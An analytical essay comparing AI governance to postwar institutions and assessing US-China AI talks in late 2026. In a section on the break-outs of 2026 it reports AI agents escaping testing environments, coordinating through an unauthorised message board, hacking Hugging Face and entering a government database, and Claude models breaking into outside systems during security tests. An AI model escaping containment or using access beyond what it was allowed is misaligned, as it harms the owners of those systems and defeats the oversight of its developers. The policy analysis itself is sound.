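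*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compared four technologies that influential people were already citing as models for AI. It included failures as well as successes.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
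| Expensive to compete in | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer thinks the right precedent depends on how AI develops. If it is dangerous, expensive and tied to physical equipment, nuclear rules are a useful guide. If the risks are small, governments could leave most decisions to technical communities, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap, he prefers the precedent of genetic engineering, where researchers and trusted scientific bodies worked out safety rules together. He warns against copying the American export controls on encryption. Determined users got strong encryption anyway, while the controls encouraged deliberately weak "export-grade" versions whose flaws were still causing problems in 2023.

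The most capable AI falls into two of these categories. Training a model takes a lot of money and specialised equipment, as enriching uranium does, but the finished model is a file that people can copy as easily as encryption software. Nuclear-style rules might therefore work until a dangerous model leaks and do very little afterwards.

### Lessons about people and politics

Zaidi and Dafoe are amazed that debates on international control got as far as they did in 1946. The war had discredited ordinary politics, and atomic scientists had enormous prestige. But some powerful supporters had other motives. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy inside his own department. Other officials wanted to reassure a worried public and expected to blame the Soviets if the talks failed.

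Politicians risk little by supporting negotiations and much more by accepting an agreement, so early support tends to look stronger than it is. The same should be true of AI, since a government or company can safely call for international oversight if it expects a rival to refuse. An offer is better evidence of sincerity if it would be painful to carry out once the rival accepted.

Secrecy made the atomic debate worse. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually told people that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. His estimate relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, so few people could check his reasoning. Security rules also kept scientists who expected a Soviet bomb much sooner from arguing their case. Military planners lacked basic facts too. A January 1946 plan called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States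 had about seven at the end of that year.

In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe counted the openness of AI research as a difference between AI and the atomic bomb, but that difference has since narrowed. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) reports that researchers have become less open because they fear misuse. If only a few insiders know what the strongest models can do, outsiders will find it hard to challenge their forecasts, just as outsiders found it hard to challenge Groves's.

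The scientists had influence but often lost control of what they started. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants how atomic energy worked and largely wrote their report. Truman then gave Baruch the power to change it, and the scientists were not prepared to respond. They had also spent much of their energy that year on a separate fight over whether the military or civilians should run the American atomic programme. Truman dismissed Oppenheimer as a "cry-baby scientist". Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that experts need political allies and skill as well as technical knowledge.

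Van der Merwe and Hadshar tell a similar story about the intellectuals around the League and the UN. Wilson had about 150 scholars prepare for the peace talks after the First World War, and critics mocked their plans as "the professors' peace". In the 1940s, pragmatists had more success than supporters of world government. The activist Clark Eichelberger, for example, linked the State Department with campaign groups, which won modest changes to the Charter, including the word "education" and an article that lets the UN consult private organisations.

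More than one case supports the note's advice about ratification. Opposition in Congress also kept the United States out of the League of Nations and the International Trade Organization. A formal American treaty on AI would need the same two-thirds vote in the Senate. Negotiators could avoid that vote with an agreement that fits within existing law, as the founders of the GATT did.

Zaidi and Dafoe recommend looking for officials who are about to leave office and may want a legacy, because Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, endorsed international control shortly before he retired. This suggestion seems weaker because departing officials cannot protect what they begin, as happened when White and Morgenthau left office soon after Bretton Woods.

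### Proposals modelled on nuclear institutions

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the great powers have never accepted comparable inspection of their own weapons work. An agency that closely supervised American and Chinese AI development would therefore go much further than the IAEA.

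They describe four arrangements that might work when AI matters to national armed forces:

| Arrangement | Who could build the most capable AI | Nearest precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | A few leading states | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Leaves the leading states free to take risks |
| Verified limits | Anyone, up to an agreed limit | None that bound the great powers in a comparable way | Requires intrusive checks on rivals |
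| International monopoly | One shared organisation | The Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which governments never adopted | States must hand over control |
| Dominance by one state or firm | Whoever is far enough ahead | The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 | Everyone else depends on the leader's restraint |

Non-proliferation is the easiest to start, because it protects the leading states' advantage and requires few checks on them. Other countries could get access to AI services in return for not building the most capable models. Non-proliferation would be enough if the danger levelled off once the leading states had learned to build safe systems. But if each advance gave them new reasons to take risks, limiting the number of developers would only delay an accident.

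Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The great powers agreed to give up biological weapons in 1972, but they had nuclear weapons as a substitute, and the treaty had no inspections. The Soviet Union then violated it flagrantly. The 1972 treaty on missile defences restricted a technology that barely worked, and the United States withdrew from the treaty once the technology looked more promising.

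This record is discouraging, but the category is narrow. It excludes limits on deployment and agreements about weapons that had substitutes or were of doubtful use, which leaves few arms agreements. The inspected missile cuts from 1987 onward don't qualify either, but they show that rivals can allow each other's inspectors into military bases.

An international monopoly on training the most capable AI models would follow the logic of the 1946 proposals for international control of atomic energy. Any other large training centre would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to judge its owners' intentions. Supporters sometimes call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. It raises the question of who would control the organisation. In 1946 a Soviet adviser expected any international atomic authority to be American in practice, and a Chinese official could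 expect the same of an international AI laboratory today.

Campaigners also tried to put aviation under international control, and some wanted an international air force. *Silicon Sovereigns* recounts how governments seriously discussed the idea in the 1930s and 1940s but settled for modest oversight of civil flying. States have thus considered and rejected international ownership of two technologies.

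### How governing AI differs from the problems of the 1940s

The most obvious difference is that no world war has just weakened the governments and organisations that might resist new rules. In 1945 Germany and Japan had no say, most of Europe needed American help, and the League of Nations had already failed. Today every government that would lose from a new rule can object, and existing organisations have members and staff to defend them. This makes a settlement as broad as that of 1945 much harder to reach. Narrow agreements are less affected, since governments concluded the test ban and founded the WTO in peacetime.

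Private ownership makes agreement harder but may make enforcement easier. A 1946 American law gave the government ownership of all fissionable material, so the government could offer to share control. AI belongs mostly to companies. *Silicon Sovereigns* reports that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford tracked. Companies can lobby against a treaty, as business groups did against the International Trade Organization, and they often know more than the officials who regulate them. But Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that governments can fine a company that breaks the rules much more easily than they can punish a state. That advantage would shrink if governments took over the most advanced work.

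Software is much harder to contain than plutonium. IAEA inspectors can detect a theft because the stolen material is no longer in the plant. Someone who copies an AI model leaves the original where it was, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Governments also cannot be sure of getting every copy back. This is a strong reason to doubt any plan that starts only after a dangerous model exists.

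The computing power that developers use for training is a better target. The largest models need huge numbers of specialised chips, and as of 2024 only one company, ASML, made the machines that print the most advanced ones. Unlike software, a chip can be in only one place at a time, so inspectors could track chips from the factory to the data centre. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this equipment may be easier to regulate than nuclear technology was.

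Counting chips would become less effective as training methods improve. To take invented figures, suppose training a certain model takes 100,000 chips for three months. A government that had secretly kept 50,000 chips would need six months. If better methods halved the computing required each year, two years later the same chips could train an equally capable model in six weeks. Inspectors would have to find ever smaller hidden stocks to prevent a government from training such a model.

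Verification is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion or count missile silos from outside, but a training run gives fewer outward signs. Inspectors who saw enough to rule out cheating might also learn valuable secrets. The Soviet Union faced this problem in 1946, when foreign inspectors could have revealed the locations of its atomic plants to American bombers. The problem is worse for cyber weapons because, unlike missiles, they may become useless once the other side knows which flaws they exploit.

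The speed of AI development also counts against long treaties. The IAEA opened three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it. If a new generation of AI models appeared every year, an organisation that took as long to set up would open three generations late. Rules written early may address the wrong risk, while rules written late may come after the technology has spread too far. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Fast development strengthens the case for preparing drafts in advance, and for agreements that set general aims and let a technical body update the details.

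In 1945 the United States was far ahead of every other country, but in AI it now has a rival in China. Neither is dominant enough to offer the other Ikenberry's bargain of strategic restraint. But arms control may work better between near equals. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal power might have helped the United States and the Soviet Union find a balanced deal in 1946. The two countries did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviets had largely caught up. A government that thinks it might lose a race also has more reason to want limits on it.

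A deal between near equals to limit a technology still needs a point at which both have enough of it. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, another warhead added little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point for AI. If more capable AI always brings a further military or economic advantage, both sides will keep wanting to break the limit.

AI's economic value makes bans and long pauses unlikely. Atomic power was mostly a hope in 1946, so governments would have given up little by sharing it, but companies and workers already depend on AI. That value could also attract countries to an agreement. Countries joined the WTO partly to keep access to American and European markets, and they might accept AI rules to keep access to the best models. Leading states can also sell a model's services over the internet without handing over the model. This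 is safer than exporting a reactor, which can make plutonium, but customers would worry the supplier could cut them off.

### Institutions that AI would enforce

Rules made for AI might last much longer than those of 1945 if AI also enforced them, as MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly any intellectual work that people can.

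MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then gives the AGI authority over the army and police, which by then consist largely of machines, and stores copies of the original AGI in several places. As the working versions learn and change, a stored copy checks that their goal has not changed. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of the American founders and ask what they meant.

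Two rival countries could do something similar with a treaty. Each would build its military and law-enforcement systems to obey the treaty and examine the other's to confirm that they do. This would address one of the main weaknesses of the UN Charter, which gives the Security Council no forces of its own. But it would require a reliable way to read an AI's goals from its internal workings.

MacAskill also argues that temporary control could grow into lasting control, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure itself for another 20, then 40, and so on. The idea is sound, but the result depends heavily on the chance of success at each stage. If that chance were always 90%, the government would have about a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would cover 10,230 years. That would be remarkable for any institution, but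 the chance would keep falling towards zero as stages were added. If the risk of failure instead halved at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. So the risk has to fall a lot with each stage for control to last. MacAskill gives reasons why it might, but doesn't show that it would.

MacAskill answers the usual objection, that history has always been in flux, by comparing history to a ball on a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable until it settles. He points out that leaders die, children reject their parents' values, and inventions upset governments, and he thinks advanced AI could weaken all these causes of change. He is not confident that this will happen, but in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives more than a one in three chance that AI will start to accelerate its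 own progress explosively within ten years.

The first practical objection is that developers would have to get the AGI's goals right, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Stored copies protect against fire and sabotage, but they all share any mistake in the original, and comparing new versions with them would preserve that mistake.

Strict enforcement could also remove the flexibility that helped the 1945 institutions survive. UN members got around the Charter's text with new practices, such as counting abstentions as consent. An enforcer that followed the text literally would have blocked many of the decisions that kept the Security Council working. One that followed the founders' intentions might have allowed those decisions, but the founders often disagreed about what they intended. An AGI enforcer would have to choose an interpretation, and members who disliked its choice could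 not simply start a new practice.

A reader of MacAskill's summary also objects that several immortal institutions with conflicting values might fight until some of them disappeared. In his longer paper, MacAskill partly answers this by saying that rivals could all survive indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. But he acknowledges that defenders' advantages have been temporary in the past.

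States would also have to agree to give up control of their forces, and UN members never fulfilled even the much smaller commitment in Article 43. A government might still create such a system at home, where it needs no foreign consent. AI could plausibly help some institutions last well beyond eighty years, but for them to last permanently, several uncertain developments would all have to go right.

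### Lasting rules or provisional ones

The 1940s give reasons to act quickly when an opportunity arises, since some choices, such as giving France a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, would have been very hard to make later. But founders who act quickly know less, and any mistakes they write into lasting rules will persist.

A calculation shows when a temporary rule is better than a permanent one. Suppose founders think a rule has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good a year and a 30% chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it lasts 80 years whether or not it works, its expected value is 320. Suppose instead that it expires after five years, by which time everyone knows whether it works, and members drop it if it is harmful. The first five years have an expected value of 20. If members would certainly renew a good rule, the remaining 75 years add 525, for a total of 545.

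However, they might fail to renew it because the opportunity has passed. The temporary rule is better only if the chance of renewing a good rule is above about 57%. If founders were 90% sure from the start that the rule was good, that chance would have to be above 89%. Permanence therefore makes most sense for a rule that founders are very sure about and would struggle to pass again.

*Bootstrapping to viatopia* proposes starting with very short commitments. The country leading in AI could pause its most advanced development for one month, then extend the pause if its leaders needed longer. Countries could also hold a one-month convention and adopt a temporary constitution for one year. A one-month commitment is easier to accept than a ten-year one, and countries could use newer information and better AI advice when deciding whether to extend it.

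Readers of the essay raised two good objections. A series of longer and longer constitutions could become permanent without anyone choosing that. People who oppose a long pause may also reject a short one because they expect it to be extended.

How long the older agreements lasted depended heavily on what happened if members did nothing. The provisional GATT lasted for decades because it stayed in force until something replaced it, while New START expired. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided both problems by setting a 25-year term and requiring a conference to decide on its extension. The same design could work for AI, with permanent rules kept for narrow prohibitions that almost nobody expects to regret, but the term should be much shorter.

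### Does it take a catastrophe?

Some people think governments will accept strong rules for AI only after a disaster. The settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 all followed major wars, and the hotline and the test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis. Vermeer adds that a proposed pause in AI development failed in 2023, when even many of its signatories ignored it. He thinks the result might be different after an incident that made the public "starkly aware" of catastrophic risks.

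Biologists, however, agreed on a pause before anyone had been hurt. In the early 1970s researchers learned to combine DNA from different organisms and worried that altered microbes might cause cancer. They voluntarily stopped certain experiments, and in 1975 about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming the experiments. The field was small and the dispute was mostly technical, which made agreement easier than it would be for AI. Still, the case shows that a credible warning can sometimes persuade people to accept limits before a disaster happens.

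Hiroshima is the strongest evidence that even a catastrophe may not be enough to bring a dangerous technology under control. The bombing made the danger of atomic weapons clear, yet governments failed to control them. It also showed the weapon's military value, and Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks later. An AI-assisted attack could likewise frighten the public while persuading armed forces that they need the technology.

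Fear can also make worse policies popular. While only the United States had the bomb, several American generals favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, long known as a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten one. After an AI disaster, a leading state might likewise prefer sabotage or war to negotiation.

A disaster probably helps mainly by making existing arrangements easier to replace and by bringing together leaders who would otherwise be busy elsewhere. Other events can do part of this. A summit or an expiring treaty can create a deadline, and the threat of losing access to a large market can overcome a veto, as it did when governments replaced the GATT. Such events create smaller opportunities for change than a world war does, but large enough ones for a useful agreement.

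Waiting for a catastrophe is a poor plan even if one would help. Countries founded the UN only after the Second World War had killed more than 60 million people. An AI disaster might also leave nobody able to make new rules, especially if humans had lost control of the systems involved. A smaller disaster might not happen in time. If there were a 5% chance each year of an incident serious enough to change minds, and one in three such incidents led to a good agreement, the chance of a good agreement within ten years would be only about 15%.

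People who are convinced that only a disaster will move governments still have reason to prepare drafts beforehand, as Pasvolsky did for the UN.

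## Whether a window for AI governance is open in 2026

When governments founded the UN, an observer could have seen that five conditions held. A great war had shaken every country involved, officials had drafts ready, and a few states could decide for the rest. The strongest of those states would accept some rules itself, and its voters and legislators would accept that decision.

Checking AI against these conditions alone would be misleading, because they are drawn from a case that succeeded. Two other plans from the same years met most of the conditions but failed.

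| | UN Charter, 1945 | Atomic control, 1946 | Trade organisation, 1948–1950 | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared shock | Met | Met | Met, but fading | Partly met |
| Drafts ready in advance | Met | Met | Met | Partly met |
| A few states able to decide | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Leading state willing to bind itself | Partly met, since it kept a veto | Only after others accepted controls | Met by the president | Absent |
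| Consent at home | Met | Never tested | Absent | Partly met |

One missing condition was apparently enough to make each of those plans fail, so meeting four of the five is little reason for optimism. The list also leaves out what was probably the biggest obstacle in 1946, a rival that wanted the bomb more than an agreement.

### The break-outs of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of OpenAI's testing environments. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI described the episode in September. Also in September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of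 health statistics.

Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their own models.

Governments have been paying more attention to AI. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate that September, whereas five delegations had raised it four years earlier. Guterres named three existential threats: runaway AI, the climate crisis and inequality. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that the subject belongs before the Council because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain.

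As far as is publicly known, the break-outs killed nobody. They gave governments a reason to talk, but unlike the war by 1945, they had not weakened those who might object to new rules. Governments can also mention AI in speeches without committing to anything.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold talks between the United States and China (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That was two months before the Hugging Face attack, so the break-outs did not start these talks either. The break-outs may well have influenced what the talks were about, since a channel for reporting incidents is easier to justify once incidents have happened.

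Countries are not equally alarmed about AI. In a 32-country Ipsos survey published in 2026, people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited. The best-documented break-outs involved American models. A Chinese official could reasonably regard them as an American failure, so they are a weaker basis for joint action than a war that both countries had fought.

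### Plenty of drafts, but no official one

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel can inform policy but not prescribe it, and governments use the Dialogue to exchange views, not to negotiate a treaty. Neither has a mandate to write an agreement, but both could help prepare one, much as the consultants on atomic energy prepared Acheson's committee in 1946.

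In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, went further and published a complete draft agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs and tracks the specialised chips they need. Governments also have a finished treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. It mainly covers human rights and leaves out national defence.

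AI companies have also made proposals. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed ways to pace AI development. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI has suggested defining such a limit by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a one in five chance has a perplexity of 5, so lower perplexity means better predictions. The measure is attractive because inspectors could check a single number on a text that the developer has never seen.

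Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can improve it without making it better at predicting text. The superpowers' 1972 limit on missile launchers had a similar flaw because it did not cover warheads. Kaplan's objections are strong, but a flawed measure could still be useful if the parties are ready to revise it.

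The AI drafts are in one respect better preparation than the founders of the UN had, because outsiders have debated them in public and found some faults early. But Hull's draft of December 1943 came from the US government, which would have to sign the result, and Roosevelt approved it within weeks. None of the AI drafts has that kind of backing from Washington or Beijing.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

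Of the conditions for an open window, the one 2026 meets best is that only a few governments need to agree. Companies in the United States and China develop nearly all of the most capable models, so a rule that both governments agreed on and enforced would cover most of the problem for now. Few governments can do much about frontier AI alone.

US and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but they never held a second round. The new talks started inside trade negotiations, where the two teams had exchanges on AI that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid, in-depth and constructive. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the same time.

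Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements, which are nearly identical. But the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "in November 2026".

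It is unclear whether that round took place. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026) reports that on 8 October a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the question to another department. Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the next round as scheduled for November. The round may have taken place without publicity or been postponed, or the governments may have counted the summit as the round.

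Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that they both wanted at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must be involved when armed forces use AI to make decisions.

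Bessent described this pledge in three different ways in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the first version, a human takes part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, AI may not act autonomously in "major military actions", and in the third, no major operation may begin without a human being involved. The third version would allow a general to order an offensive in which thousands of drones choose their own targets, but the first would not.

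Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. Compliance would be hard to check from outside, because a drone that picks its own target looks the same as one that waits for an operator. The pledge still goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in November 2024, when they agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

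### An incident channel and the hotline of 1963

American officials and journalists have compared the AI channel to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. Both are cheap, need no Senate vote, and remove no weapons or computers. Both address the danger that one side will mistake an accident for an attack.

But the hotline only had to carry messages that leaders already wanted to send. The AI channel is meant for reporting that one of a country's models has got out of control, which its government would often rather hide. A closer precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

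Suppose a Chinese model escapes and starts probing American power companies. If Beijing stays silent and Washington traces the model to China, there is a 10% chance that Washington mistakes the probing for a deliberate attack, which would do China 100 units of harm. An alert would cut that chance to 2%, reducing the expected harm by 8 units. If admitting the escape does China 5 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, China should send the alert.

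If there is only an even chance that anyone would trace the model, Beijing's expected loss from silence falls from 10 units to 5. The alert then saves only 3, and Beijing does better to say nothing. (All these figures are invented.) Software is often hard to trace, so a purely voluntary channel may produce the fewest reports of the incidents that most need reporting.

Governments have hidden accidents before. The Soviet Union did not announce the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl until Swedish monitors picked up the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that obliges countries to report such accidents to their neighbours.

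The details of the AI channel therefore matter more than its existence. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports Bessent's view that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents. This would allow warnings but not require them. As of 17 November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

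Some people in China want more than the channel the two governments announced. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, sets out an agenda for November. The two countries would first agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if someone fails to report. The commentary also proposes giving more countries a say. The channel would be much more useful if the governments adopted the reporting rules.

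Even a well-designed communication channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined.

Hopeful observers do not claim that the September agreement contained much. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports analysts' view that the AI channel will matter more in the long run than the extended tariff truce. In Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, sees the working groups and crisis channels as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal friendship. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues for regular contact before an emergency.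 Yuyuan Tantian went further and declared the policy window open, after speaking to a Californian state senator, a former OpenAI engineer and regular participants in unofficial talks. Most of these people already favour cooperation.

Sceptics can point to the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who said the September summit had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Chow also reports that former American officials have defended the talks partly as a way to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. This is a good argument for attending, but it also gives Beijing an equally good reason to reveal little.

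The sceptics are right about what exists so far. The hotline gives the hopeful side some support, because the test ban followed it within seven weeks, but negotiators had already been working on a test ban for five years. More than ten weeks after the September summit, the two governments have still not published rules for the channel itself.

### What the United States has been willing to accept

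Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier he had told the council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international organisations to control AI centrally. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the General Assembly's appointments to the UN scientific panel, although the panel can do nothing except write reports.

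China took the opposite position in the Council. In July 2025 it had already proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. In the Oval Office, Xi urged that AI remain "under human control", as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. Some of this may be sincere. But while the United States blocks global rules, China can support them without having to follow them. If the United States accepted them, China would have to open its own laboratories and data centres to foreigners, and nobody knows whether it would.

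Trump's own language has become milder. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. According to Mills, he also said at the summit that he would leave AI regulation exactly where it was, with the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. By early November he told Reuters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on the day he spoke of minimum guardrails in Shenzhen, he also said publicly that he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it.

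None of these statements requires the United States to give anything up. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. AsiaOne reports that the most advanced chip China may buy is still Nvidia's second-tier H200.

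There may be good security reasons for these limits on China, but strategic restraint would require the United States to limit itself. For example, it could offer to delay a powerful model until both countries had tested it, or to let Chinese experts see how it behaved in safety tests. The administration has offered neither, so this condition is absent.

How much this matters depends on the kind of agreement. The United States secured the UN Charter while binding itself very little, because the other great powers kept the same freedom. Two governments can likewise exchange warnings and testing methods without either giving up much. But verified limits on training would require each side to stop doing something it wants to do, and shared ownership would require even more.

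### Guterres's one-year deadline

Other governments want to move faster. An international summit met in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. The next day, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Guterres had called for a globally inclusive framework on AI risks within twelve months, arguing that humanity needs international oversight to keep control of the technology.

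A year is not impossible, since governments signed the UN Charter only sixteen months after Roosevelt approved the American draft. But they had agreed on the main aim before they started, and the United States was the chief sponsor. Guterres also leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to take over the work.

Willing countries could go ahead without the United States, as they did when they replaced the WTO's appeals court. The Center on International Cooperation says coalitions of like-minded states are already forming alongside the American-Chinese deal and the UN's processes. Such a coalition could require safety tests for any model sold in its member countries, and American companies might comply to keep their customers there. It could do much less about models that companies build and use only at home, even though a break-out can begin with one of these models.

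### American voters and Congress

Most Americans are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These figures are similar to the 80% who supported holding the San Francisco conference, but they measure concern about AI rather than support for an agreement. People in 1945 were approving a particular event that their government had planned. People who think AI is moving too fast might favour a treaty, stricter national laws, or simply fewer data centres, and they might change their minds if a treaty appeared to help China. Their concern still makes it easier to win support for an agreement.

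Congress has not settled on a domestic law either. In October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The bill would override some state rules and let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state rules. A national law would make an international agreement easier to reach, since the United States can hardly promise other countries tests that it does not require at home.

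The Republicans lost the midterm elections in November, and the new Congress meets in January. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thinks these losses give Trump a reason to seek farm deals with China. They do not obviously give him a reason to seek an AI treaty, which would still need the approval of two thirds of the Senate. A president can set up an arrangement such as the incident channel without a vote, but a later president can drop it the same way.

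Congress could prepare for an international agreement on AI now, as it did for the UN with its resolutions of 1943. A resolution supporting, say, mutual notification of serious AI incidents would oblige the government to do very little. The vote on it would show other countries whether legislators, whose votes they would eventually need, share the public's worry about AI seen in polls.

### What could pass through the window now

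A broad settlement for AI is not possible for now, however many drafts exist, because the United States is unwilling to accept limits. A small agreement is still possible. The 1963 hotline required two governments, a recent scare and leaders who wanted to avoid another one, and those conditions roughly hold now.

Abiri sensibly suggests that the two governments should turn next to what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods fits this suggestion. Common tests would give both countries a basis for deciding later whether to slow down, without requiring either to do so now.

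The talks have a weakness that the UN's planners did not face. They grew out of trade negotiations, and Bessent, the treasury secretary, speaks for the American side in both. The tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027, although the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it. A trade deal could advance AI cooperation, but a quarrel over tariffs, chips or rare earths could just as easily end it for reasons unrelated to AI.

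Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Another statement that humans should stay in control would add little, but they could publish a list of the incidents each side must report, the deadline for reporting them, and the office that takes the call. That list would be the first part of the September agreement that anyone could check.
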